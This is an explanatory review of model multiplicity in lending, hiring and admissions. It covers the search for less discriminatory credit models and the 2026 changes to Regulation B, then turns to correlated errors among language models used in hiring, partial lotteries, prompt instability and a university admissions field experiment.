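Gillis and colleagues developed a search method that produces an actual model. In their study, the outcome is repayment, so a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false positive is an approved applicant who defaults.

They began with profit. If a lender earns R on a repaid loan and loses L on a default, it should approve an applicant whose probability of repaying is at least

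L / (L + R)

If a default costs three times what a good loan earns, this threshold is 75%. A model could then keep its accuracy and still lose money by exchanging false negatives for false positives. Gillis and colleagues therefore constrained both error rates:

minimize the largest gap in false negative rates between groups

subject to: false negative rate ≤ the current model's + a small allowance

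and: false positive rate ≤ the current model's + a small allowance

The allowance was zero when the current model was a logistic regression and half a point when it was a random forest. They searched all linear classifiers with integer programming, the method that Marx and colleagues used on the rearrest data. If the search finishes, it either finds the linear model with the smallest gap or proves that no linear model meets the constraints. The proof doesn't cover other types of model or features the lender didn't collect.

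Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three datasets, two types of current model and three scenarios. They trained the current model on 60% of each dataset, searched for an alternative on another 20% (the audit data) and tested both models on the remaining 20%. The table shows the results for logistic regressions in the ordinary scenario, with the current model's figure before the alternative's. The groups are men and women in German Credit, and applicants with and without a thin credit file in the FICO loan data. Having a thin file is not a protected characteristic, but it sometimes serves as a stand-in for one.

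| Data | Gap in false negative rates | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, audit | 13.9% → 3.3% | 52.3% → 50.9% | 9.6% → 8.6% |
| FICO, test | 10.2% → 2.3% | 51.2% → 52.1% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German Credit, audit | 12.3% → 0% | 36.2% → 0% | 30.5% → 28.8% |
| German Credit, test | 6.9% → 4.7% | 42.4% → 20.9% | 34.4% → 62.3% |

On the FICO data, most of the reduction in the gap carried over to new applicants. On German Credit, the search used data on only about 200 people, with 56 features, and found a model that fitted those people suspiciously well. On the test data, that model approved 62.3% of the applicants who would default.

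Gillis and colleagues report that the gap fell on the test data in 15 of the 18 audits. But by their published figures, only two of the 18 alternatives also kept both error rates no higher than the current model's. The FICO alternative raised both rates by about one percentage point, which could be chance in a test of about 2,100 people. A real increase of that size would be expensive for the lender. Of 1,000 applicants, half of whom would repay, the current model approves 244 who would repay and 58 who would default. If each default cancels the profit on three repaid loans, the lender keeps the profit on 70 loans. The alternative approves about 240 who would repay and 63 who would default, so the lender keeps the profit on about 50.

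Gillis and colleagues regard the model the search returns as evidence that the lender should go back to development and build a better model, but they don't suggest that the lender should adopt whatever the search finds.

Their measure of the gap also differs from the approval rates that courts usually consider. Two groups can have equal false negative rates but unequal approval rates if more people in one group would repay. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, warn that equalizing outcomes can make errors more unequal if a lender's decisions about the most vulnerable borrowers are noisy and inaccurate. They propose balancing the goals of equal outcomes and equal errors.

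### Why the smallest gap is too good to be true

A developer who trains 100 models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap will usually choose one whose measured gap is small partly by chance. Suppose the average model has a true gap of ten percentage points and any two models disagree on 10% of applicants. With 500 applicants from each group, each model's measured gap has its own random error, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The lowest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is typically 2.5 standard deviations below the average.

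| Applicants in the sample | True variation between models (standard deviation) | Measured gap of the chosen model | Its expected gap on new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 6.5 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 5.7 points | 8.6 points |
| 10,000 | none | 8.9 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 7.3 points | 7.7 points |

In the first row, the search appears to remove a third of the gap but actually removes none of it. In the second, only a third of the apparent reduction is real. A larger sample helps, as does measuring the chosen model's gap on applicants whose data wasn't used to choose it. Cooper and colleagues found a related problem in the rearrest data, where large disparities in individual models often reflected chance variation in the training sample.

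Laufer and colleagues tested this search on real data. They trained 10,000 versions of each model and drew as many as 100 at a time. From each draw, they chose the version with the smallest gap in approval rates on one sample, then measured it on another. On the Adult data, the chosen random forest had a gap about one point smaller than the average version's and performed slightly better on their weighted measure. The chosen logistic regression model had a gap 1.7 points smaller than average but performed somewhat worse.

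On German Credit, they found no statistically significant reduction. The model chosen from 100 had the smallest gap on the test data 0.4% to 1.8% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 1% for a model picked at random.

This is evidence against the rule that Scherer and others proposed. Even an honest search will often reject a model that later turns out to have a smaller gap, so a lender could be punished for searching. The rejected model matters more if the lender's own data had clearly shown that it was better.

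A dishonest lender could exploit the same luck, which researchers call D-hacking. It could retrain a model 100 times, publish the lowest gap as measured on the sample it used to choose the model, and claim an improvement that would not hold for new applicants. Gillis and colleagues add that a lender could try different measures of disparity until it found one by which no alternative model was better.

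Applicants' lawyers could also exploit chance. Suppose two models looked identical during development and the lender picked one. The other may happen to have a smaller gap among the people who apply after deployment. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court should use only data available before deployment to decide whether the lender did wrong, although later data may help to decide which model the lender should use from then on.

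Both sides have usually seen all the data by the time of a trial, which makes it harder for a court to evaluate an alternative model. A sufficiently complicated model could memorize the right answer for every past borrower and approve everyone who applied later. It would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no gap in approval rates between groups on the new ones, but no lender could use it. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must look beyond measured results and judge whether an alternative would reasonably be expected to work on new applicants, with more suspicion of complex models than simple ones.

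### When to stop searching

Critics of a duty to search say the search has no natural stopping point, because another model might always have a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the smallest gap is computationally intractable in general. They also showed that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model with a gap close to the smallest, so the difficulty disappears if the law requires lenders to look only for significantly better alternatives.

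Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, worked out when a lender can stop retraining. The lender sets a cost c for training another model and a value b for each unit by which the gap falls. It can stop once

b × expected reduction from one more model ≤ c

The lender doesn't know the expected reduction, so the method calculates an upper limit on it that holds with high probability, even though the lender keeps checking the results while retraining. The lender could show this limit to a court as evidence that more retraining would hardly have helped.

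On credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that each new model after about the 60th reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. Returns also diminish under the table's bell-curve assumption, where the best of 60 models is typically 2.3 standard deviations better than average and the best of 100 is only 2.5. However, the guarantee covers only the training procedure the lender chose to repeat. Different features or another type of model might still reduce the gap much more.

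*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a statistical test of whether any alternative exists. An alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects, so a lender cannot close the gap by making worse decisions about one group.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), the nonprofit Upturn and several academics interviewed 35 people who work in fair lending. They found that search methods varied widely. A few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest within 1–2% of the best performance. Several complained that regulators had never specified how to test. *Algorithmic UDAP* found that some lenders use a different rule of thumb and accept an alternative whose performance falls within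 the current model's margin of error, while others accept one that still beats an earlier version of their own model.

Hays and colleagues note that in 2020 the US housing department said a less discriminatory alternative should not impose "materially greater costs" on a company. In 2023 the department said that some increase in cost would not by itself rule an alternative out.

The best-documented dispute involves Upstart, which uses machine learning and unusual data, such as borrowers' education, to assess applications for consumer loans. In December 2020 it agreed with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. Relman Colfax found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants. It found no disparities in pricing, and no evidence that any of the model's variables was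 a close stand-in for a protected characteristic.

Black and colleagues, two of whom had advised the Legal Defense Fund during the monitorship, report that the monitor then searched for alternatives by trying different combinations of the model's features and different training settings. Upstart scored models by combining their errors in predicting default and early repayment. The monitor calculated how much this score would vary by chance, which gave a 68% range of 10 points either side of the average and a 95% range of 20 points. It reasoned that a model within the range was probably about as useful as the current one.

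One alternative reduced the approval gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants and stayed within the narrower range. Another reduced them further but stayed within only the wider range. Upstart objected that the monitor's approach would "unacceptably compromise" accuracy and declined to adopt it. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), the company adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations.

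Upstart's objection has some merit, because a model whose score falls within the current model's margin of error may still be worse. The rule would also require more of a lender with less data, whose margin would be wider. Comparing the two models directly on the same loans would usually be more precise. But Upstart's position would let a lender reject any alternative with a measurable loss in performance, which could rule out almost all of them. The parties agreed that regulators should clarify what they expect.

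The search also took too long to help anyone directly. In September 2022, Relman Colfax identified a model that would probably have been a viable alternative, but Upstart had already updated its own model. The monitor could only recommend that the company apply the same methods to the new one. Upstart describes its own approach to finding alternatives in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*. Adversarial debiasing usually means training a second model to guess applicants' group from the first model's predictions, and adjusting the first model to make guessing harder.

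### The law in December 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2023 it urged lenders to search for less discriminatory models. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability, arguing that this liability pressures businesses to consider race. The CFPB proposed a new version of Regulation B that November and issued the final rule on April 22, 2026 (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) calls the rule the most significant change since the regulation began.

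The rule, effective July 21, 2026, removes the "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact. According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB concluded that the act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic does not refer to the effects of a lender's actions. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* adds that the bureau cited Supreme Court case law, which has not recognized disparate impact claims under every discrimination statute.

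People can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages despite the rule, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which also covers credit cards and personal loans like Upstart's, allows such claims. Lower courts have allowed them under that act, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's new reading.

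States can also enforce their own laws. Laufer and colleagues cite New Jersey's January 2025 guidance on algorithmic discrimination among official statements that instruct companies to search for less discriminatory alternatives. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that included disparate impact from its automated underwriting.

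Supporters of the doctrine argue that unnecessary barriers do the same harm whether or not they are intended, and that a ban on intentional discrimination will miss most of what an algorithm does. The National Consumer Law Center, in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, says the new rule guts the bureau's fair lending enforcement. Opponents answer that Congress banned discrimination, not unequal results, and that lenders can't plan for a duty with no clear limit. They also object that companies may balance outcomes by race to protect themselves.

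Multiplicity weakens the argument that narrowing a gap must reduce accuracy, although the size of the gain depends heavily on the data. It doesn't settle the disagreement over whether an unintended gap should be illegal. For now, a national lender that stops looking for alternatives still risks legal claims from mortgage applicants and state attorneys general.

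## Screening job applicants with a shared model

An employer can choose an accurate model with no gap between groups and still turn away a qualified applicant whom an equally accurate model would have selected for an interview. Discrimination law offers this applicant little help, because the choice of model hurt an individual rather than a protected group. Scholars disagree about whether the employer has wronged the applicant.

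The question matters more when many employers buy the same software. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) cites a 2023 report that over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used automated hiring tools from the same vendor, HireVue.

### Does one arbitrary rejection wrong anyone?

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued that a single arbitrary decision by an employer or lender does not in itself wrong the person it affects. They considered what people could mean when they complain that a decision is arbitrary, and looked for a version of the complaint that matters morally.

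Calling a decision arbitrary might mean that it is unpredictable. Applicants may have a right to predictability if the employer advertised certain criteria and they spent time applying on that basis. But the employer's fault is then closer to breaking a promise, which an employer who announced no criteria has not done.

An arbitrary decision might instead be one that follows no rule. An algorithm always follows a rule, though it may be too complicated for an applicant to understand. Creel and Hellman agree that explanations are useful, because they help expose the use of race or sex, let people correct false records and show them what to improve. None of these benefits depends on a general right to non-arbitrary decisions.

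The most plausible meaning of "arbitrary" is that the decision lacked a good reason. If the employer had a duty to serve the public or the applicant, the wrong would be breaking that duty, whether or not the decision was arbitrary. The remaining reasons are those that serve the employer's own aims, so a hiring rule is arbitrary if the evidence suggests that it serves those aims badly overall. One mistaken rejection doesn't show this, since every rule produces some mistakes. Even an arbitrary rule would wrong applicants only if employers owed them a duty to pursue the employers' own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no basis for such a duty. For example, a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but does not wrong the other applicants.

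They gave a similar answer to the principle that employers should treat like cases alike. Two equally skilled welders are alike for the purpose of hiring good welders, so a rule that accepts one and rejects the other merely serves that purpose less well than it could. An employer who rejects people because of their race does wrong them, but would still wrong them if race helped to predict performance.

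This definition of arbitrariness is narrower than the usual one in research on multiplicity, which also covers outcomes that depend on a random seed. By Creel and Hellman's definition, an employer that picks any of the most accurate models isn't acting arbitrarily. Their conclusion still applies to the unlucky applicant, because if a foolish rule doesn't wrong the people it rejects, it is hard to condemn a good rule that happens to miss someone.

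### The case for relevant reasons

On an opposing view, people are owed relevant reasons for decisions that seriously affect them. Organizations usually set formal rules for hiring, lending and admissions and divide responsibility for these decisions, partly to keep them from being inconsistent and subjective. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe how a rejected candidate may feel that the process was unfair if an equally good model would have led to an interview and the company never considered it. The company can cite its model's accuracy as a reason to use it, but not as a reason to choose it over equally accurate models.

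The usual reply is that human decisions are inconsistent too, but that is a weak argument for accepting more inconsistency. Jain, Creel and Wilson cite research in which judges disagreed with one another about the same case and with their own earlier decisions in similar ones. If applicants are owed a decision that no irrelevant factor could have changed, human interviewers have never given them one. But Jain, Creel and Wilson don't regard human inconsistency as a fair form of chance, because social biases can concentrate the bad outcomes on the same groups.

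The demand for relevant reasons is strongest where people can't go elsewhere, as in a court or a prison. Creel and Hellman accept that other rights can make arbitrariness matter, but they focus on private employers and lenders, who are mostly free to set their own criteria. A rejected job applicant can normally try another employer, but loses much of that protection when employers share a model.

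### Rejected everywhere

Suppose three employers each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions are independent, the share rejected by all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If they all use the same model with the same inputs and cut-off, the share is 50%.

| Interviews offered to an applicant | Independent decisions | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 50% |
| One | 37.5% | 0% |
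| Two | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three | 12.5% | 50% |

Applicants average 1.5 interviews in both columns, but the shared model gives all the interviews to the same half of the applicants. The gap in the share of applicants who get no interviews widens with more employers. With ten, independent decisions would exclude about one applicant in a thousand, while a shared model would still exclude half.

Creel and Hellman think that exclusion on this scale can be wrong even though each rejection on its own is not. Someone whom a whole industry turns away has fewer ways to earn a living, develop abilities or live independently. That is objectionable under many moral theories, so the exclusion needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, since it doesn't even benefit the employers. An accurate rule is partly justified because it does benefit them, but that may not be enough when the exclusion is severe.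 The benefit required depends on how many employers use the rule and how important the opportunity is.

A remedy should therefore reduce how often employers reject the same people, and a better rule may not be enough. Averaging many models makes individual predictions more stable, as it did with the rearrest data, but employers who shared the averaged model would still reject the same applicants.

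Employers could make their decisions completely independent by tossing coins, so complete independence isn't ideal either. Competent employers should often agree, especially about applicants who can't do the job. The main concern is applicants whom every employer rejects by mistake.

Giving each employer its own model may not prevent such cases. Creel and Hellman warn that different companies' models can learn the same accidental patterns if they are trained on the same data. Ganesh and colleagues add that developers who follow the same conventions tend to produce models that behave alike.

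### Shared errors among language models

Employers increasingly use large language models to read applications. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. It compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second benchmark with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

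Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. So if employers independently buy the most accurate model on the market, their models will tend to fail on the same cases. Some of the overlap may be harmless, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models are more likely to choose those.

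Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated some of the pairs themselves. The models' deviations from the human ratings were strongly correlated (about 0.65 for typical models from different companies). This figure probably overstates their shared mistakes, because if a human rater is too harsh on one résumé, every model's rating of it will look too high.

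They then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That is far fewer than the 75% a single shared model would exclude, but far more than the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) that independent random choices would exclude. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, which the measure doesn't account for.

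A shared model also has advantages once firms compete for staff. In a second simulation, 60 applicants sought jobs at 30 firms that each hired one person. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants it ranked highest received several offers and could choose among them, so the people hired got jobs they liked better. Having time to apply widely also mattered less. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired, compared with seven times when firms ranked people at random. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest model from each company, because the accuracy of the latest models outweighed their similarity. At most 30 people could be hired in any of these markets, so a shared model could hardly change how many went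 without work, but it could affect whether the same people went without each time.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, examined where the similarity comes from. They tested ten open-weight language models, each as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and again after post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions. Each version chose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time.

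The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% after post-training. If the models had been independent and equally likely to prefer either candidate, the rate would have been 11/1024, or about 1%. Much of the increase may reflect better judgment, because measures of how well each candidate matched the job explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices.

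Age bias is harder to excuse. Post-training made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older candidates, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones, even though the researchers had varied age independently of qualifications. Bone and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment on human hiring, in which discrimination against Black applicants varied greatly between employers. An applicant who meets one prejudiced manager may do better at another company, but a bias that most models share is harder to escape.

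Neither study observed real hiring. Kim and colleagues used models from 2024 and earlier, and Bone and colleagues used fairly small models and short profiles instead of full résumés. Both groups point out that auditing one model at a time can't show whether different employers exclude the same people.

### A lottery near the cut-off

Jain, Creel and Wilson propose that organizations distribute scarce opportunities partly by lottery. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is a fairness-based reason to give something to a particular person, such as need or merit. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either without a draw overrides the other's claim entirely, while a draw gives each a chance. Broome thought both people should also get a chance when one claim is only slightly stronger, so he favored lotteries that give people with stronger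 claims better odds.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. It would be hard to defend a draw in which a patient with a 1% chance of survival could beat one with a 99% chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson therefore limit the lottery to people near the cut-off. In one version, an organization gives half of its places to the highest scores and draws the other half from the people ranked next, with odds weighted by score. For 1,000 applicants and 250 interviews, this works as follows:

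| Rank by score | Usual rule | Partial lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | Interview | Interview |
| 126–250 | Interview | Draw for the remaining 125 interviews |
| 251–375 | Rejection | The same draw |
| 376–1,000 | Rejection | Rejection |

If the odds in the draw are roughly equal, each of the 250 people in it has about a 50% chance of being picked. If three employers use the same scores under the usual rule, all three reject the same 750 people. With separate draws, all three reject the bottom 625 and about an eighth of the 250 in the draw, or about 656 people in total. The draws have to be separate because if a vendor drew once and sent every employer the same list, all three would still reject the same 750 people.

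The lottery reduces accuracy only slightly because applicants near the cut-off have similar chances of doing well in the job. On average, it replaces about 62 people from ranks 126–250 with the same number from ranks 251–375. If 60% of the higher group and 56% of the lower group would do well, the employer selects about 2.5 fewer good applicants out of 250, a drop of one percentage point.

Jain, Creel and Wilson measured how much accuracy the partial lottery loses, using Swiss data on unemployed people. The task was to select the 25% most likely to remain out of work for at least a year. Selecting the people with the highest scores was correct about 63% of the time, and the partial lottery lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, or two in every 250 people selected.

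The researchers also tested a lottery based directly on disagreement between models. They retrained each type of model on 11 random samples of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter. The others entered a draw with odds proportional to the number of versions that had ranked them there. With random forests, this distributed 32% of the places by chance and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for a draw of the same size around the cut-off. An employer that has the resources to retrain its models this way can use chance mainly where they disagree.

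The person ranked 200th may still object to losing an interview to the person ranked 300th. The objection is strong if the difference between their scores is reliable, and much weaker if retraining would often reverse their order. Ganesh and colleagues use "randomness" to mean chance that someone deliberately introduces and controls, as distinct from arbitrariness, which nobody controls. The draw is random in this sense, so even an applicant who loses had a known chance of winning.

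Jain, Creel and Wilson would not use lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant has a right to a judgment on the facts and isn't competing with the others. Catalan prisons could in principle give every prisoner the lowest of several risk scores, but an employer with 250 interviews can't do the same for applicants by inviting everyone whom at least one model favors.

### People whom no good model selects

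Creel and Hellman proposed using chance differently, by picking one of many equally accurate models at random for each decision. This helps only if the models favor different people, and Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Allocation Multiplicity* that the models often favor the same people.

Allocation multiplicity means that many different selections of people would be equally useful. If 25 applicants are qualified for ten jobs, there are about 3.3 million ways to fill all ten with qualified people. Real selections include mistakes, which makes room for still more alternatives. Suppose that n′ of n applicants are qualified and that a model fills k places with k′ qualified people. The number of selections that would do exactly as well is

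C(n′, k′) × C(n − n′, k − k′)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. With ten applicants, six of them qualified, and five places of which four go to qualified people, this gives 15 × 4 = 60.

Jain, Wang and colleagues compared this full range with the selections that good models actually make. They used hospital data to select chronically ill patients for a care program from groups of 1,000 candidates. They varied the models' features, training samples, data order and weights, and each method usually produced about a thousand near-optimal models. Two selections made by these models typically agreed about a patient at least 92% of the time, while two random selections of equal usefulness agreed 69% to 80% of the time. When the program had places for a quarter of the candidates and about a third were qualified, 10% to 30% of qualified patients were not selected by any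 model.

The models were trained on the same records, so they made the same kinds of errors. For example, all of them gave lower scores to Black patients than to equally sick white patients. So employers who each picked a different model from a Rashomon set like this one would still reject many of the same qualified applicants.

The full range of equally useful selections is a demanding standard, because finding one deliberately requires knowing who is qualified, which is what the hospital was trying to predict. Calculations of how small a lender's approval gap could be have the same difficulty. A partial lottery doesn't require knowing who is qualified, and it lowered the share of qualified people selected by only about one percentage point in most settings. Jain, Wang and colleagues report that it did better than every method of varying the models, but their own figures show that varying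 the features produced more diverse selections in one of the four main settings. The lottery's advantage was clear when half of the candidates could get a place and small when only a quarter could.

### What the public prefers

Most people seem to dislike random decisions. Meyer and colleagues surveyed 358 US adults online about eight uses of AI, including tax audits, tumor detection and putting employees on probation. Participants rated a model's fairness, learned that a second model agreed with experts just as often but gave some people different answers, and then rated the first model again. The average rating did not change significantly (p = 0.70), but participants were more inclined to doubt the model's outcomes than to reject its use.

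Participants had much stronger opinions about what to do when the models disagree. Meyer and colleagues repeatedly asked them to choose between two responses at a time, from options such as keeping the original model, training a more complex one, leaving the case to a human expert or deciding at random. Participants liked the human expert best and the random choice least, and they also opposed keeping one model.

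The survey offered a purely random outcome, though, not a lottery weighted by merit and limited to close cases. None of the eight tasks involved selecting job applicants. The results show that an employer would have to explain a lottery carefully, but not that applicants would reject one after hearing the case for it. The preference for human experts rests on the assumption that they settle the disputed cases well, which needs a separate test with real applicants.

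### One language model, several answers

Different models can give different answers from the same facts, and so can a single language model. Its answer may change with the wording of the question, the order of the options or the randomness used to generate text, even without retraining.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) uses the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where different forms of a prompt give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. It measures this with ambiguity and self-consistency, comparing forms of a prompt instead of separately trained models. On a set of medical questions, changes such as reordering the options typically shifted accuracy by only about half a percentage point but altered more than half of the answers. The models were old and weak, typically with accuracy below 30%, so current hiring systems may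 be much more stable.

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested newer systems on an administrative decision. He had language models rewrite 1,000 real complaints to financial companies in 36 styles that varied the writer's apparent age, education, social class and home area. The models were told to keep every fact. Two general language models and a third system that gives a probability for each option then decided whether the customer should receive money, another remedy or nothing.

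Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. These rates are fairly high given how rare payments were. In one comparison, a model awarded money in 8.6% of versions, and at that rate two unrelated decisions would differ only about 16% of the time. Average differences between groups of writers were at most half a percentage point, so an audit that compared only group averages would have missed most of the instability.

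The systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to relevant changes of fact as to changes of style. In the system that gives probabilities, style effects that appeared across all rewriting models explained only about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came from the choice of rewriting model, the exact paraphrase, the order of the options and noise in the system. Some rewrites altered facts. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites, and one flagged important changes in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%. The instability remained among the rewrites that neither model flagged.

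An employer has to train or buy another model to learn whether that model would have reached a different decision, but it can check whether its own model is consistent by asking again with the candidates reordered or the facts reworded. Fixing the prompt, like fixing a random seed, hides any instability without removing it. In their hiring experiment, Bone and colleagues presented each pair of candidates to each model 20 times, ten times in each order.

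Removing the effect of writing style does not necessarily help. When Priest had every complaint rewritten in one standard style before the decision, one model's gaps by education and social class shrank by about 90%, but its individual decisions did not become more stable. Averaging over three standard styles reduced conflicts about money by less than one percentage point.

This instability could occasionally save an applicant from being rejected everywhere, since two employers using the same model might get different results. But it is a poor substitute for a lottery, because nobody sets the odds according to merit or limits the effect to close cases. An applicant who has the means to try several versions of a résumé may also get more chances than others.

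## Two admissions models tested on real applicants

In many organizations a model only gives advice, and a person makes the decision. Arbitrary rejections will happen less often if that person isn't swayed by differences between equally accurate models. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this on 19,545 real applications to a highly selective US university. They found no clear effect on admission, but their experiment could have missed an effect large enough to matter to applicants.

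### One applicant, two scores

The university had stopped requiring admission tests during the pandemic, just as applications were increasing. Its old scoring tool relied heavily on test results, so Lee and colleagues built models trained on past decisions to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. The models used grades, courses, subject exam results, essays, activities and personal background, but not recommendation letters or scores from the SAT and ACT, the general admission tests.

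Admissions officers saw each prediction as a score from 1 to 10, with 10 the most favorable. They could use it to decide which files to read first and to notice applicants they might otherwise overlook. They never admitted or eliminated anyone based on the score alone.

The researchers trained two models in the same way, Model 1 on the regular applicants of 2020–21 and Model 2 on the same data plus data from the year before. On held-out applicants from 2020–21, their AUCs were 86.9% and 87.8%, so each ranked a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one about seven times in eight. Yet the models gave different scores to 73.2% of the applicants in the experiment, and those scores differed by about two points on average.

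To learn whether scores sway officers, Lee and colleagues computed both models' scores for every applicant and drew at random which one to show. The officers didn't know which model a score came from. Deliberately showing some scores that were too low could also have tested this, but it would have knowingly harmed applicants. Model 2 had done slightly better in validation, but its older data might have suited the new applicants less well, so the researchers considered neither model clearly worse. They acknowledge that the draw still had a real consequence for applicants who got the less favorable score.

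Suppose that Model 1 gives an applicant 8 and Model 2 gives 5. The draw determines which number the officer sees, and it has nothing to do with the applicant's grades or essays. Among all applicants whom Model 1 scored higher, those shown the higher score and those shown the lower one are therefore alike on average in every other respect. Any systematic difference in their admission rates must come from the score. The same holds for applicants whom Model 2 scored higher, and the overall effect is

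effect = w₁ × (rate with Model 1 shown − rate with Model 2 shown) + w₂ × (rate with Model 2 shown − rate with Model 1 shown)

The first bracket covers applicants whom Model 1 scored higher, the second covers those whom Model 2 scored higher, and w₁ and w₂ are the two groups' shares of all disagreements.

| Model with the higher score | Applicants | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference in points (standard error) |
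|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% | +0.29 (0.48) |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% | +0.56 (0.46) |
| Either | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | +0.42 (0.33) |

If the score had no effect, chance would produce an overall difference at least this large about 21% of the time (p = 0.21).

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of 1.1 points would improve an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.9 points. It can rule out that officers simply follow the score, but not that the score has a moderate influence on them.

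Lee and colleagues also argued that if officers were responding to the scores, the effect should grow with the gap between the two scores, and they found no such pattern. However, their breakdown by gap has the wrong sign in the rows for applicants whom Model 1 scored higher. For example, it lists an effect of −3.7 points for a group in which the university admitted 5.3% with the higher score shown and 1.6% with the lower. The next table shows the effects recalculated from the published admission rates, with the two groups combined.

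| Gap between scores | Applicants | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% | −0.5 (0.5) |
| 2 | 3,880 | 4.9% | 3.7% | +1.2 (0.7) |
| 3 | 2,213 | 4.0% | 1.6% | +2.4 (0.7) |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.7% | 3.3% | +0.4 (1.1) |
| 5 | 462 | 0.4% | 4.7% | −4.3 (1.5) |
| 6 | 164 | 2.4% | 1.2% | +1.2 (2.1) |

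The corrected figures still show no steady increase, but they are less reassuring. Across gaps of two to six points, the higher score raised admission from about 3.1% to 4.2%, a difference of 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 0.4. Nobody planned this grouping before seeing the results, so it is weak evidence. An officer swayed by a three-point gap should also be swayed by a five-point gap, but the effect reversed there. However, that reversal comes from one admission against 11. The pattern is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more applicants.

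The university admitted more of the applicants with high displayed scores, which Lee and colleagues took as a sign that the scores mattered. But the models were designed to predict officers' decisions, so the scores would correlate with admissions even if no officer looked at them. Because every officer saw a score for every applicant, the experiment can't show what effect the scores had. Officers may have ignored them, or used them while discounting small differences. As Lee and colleagues point out, these two behaviors could lead to very different results at a university that relied more on its model.

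### Bail decisions with and without a score

Most field experiments compare decisions made with and without a score, not decisions made with two rival scores. They still show how much a model's advice can change a decision.

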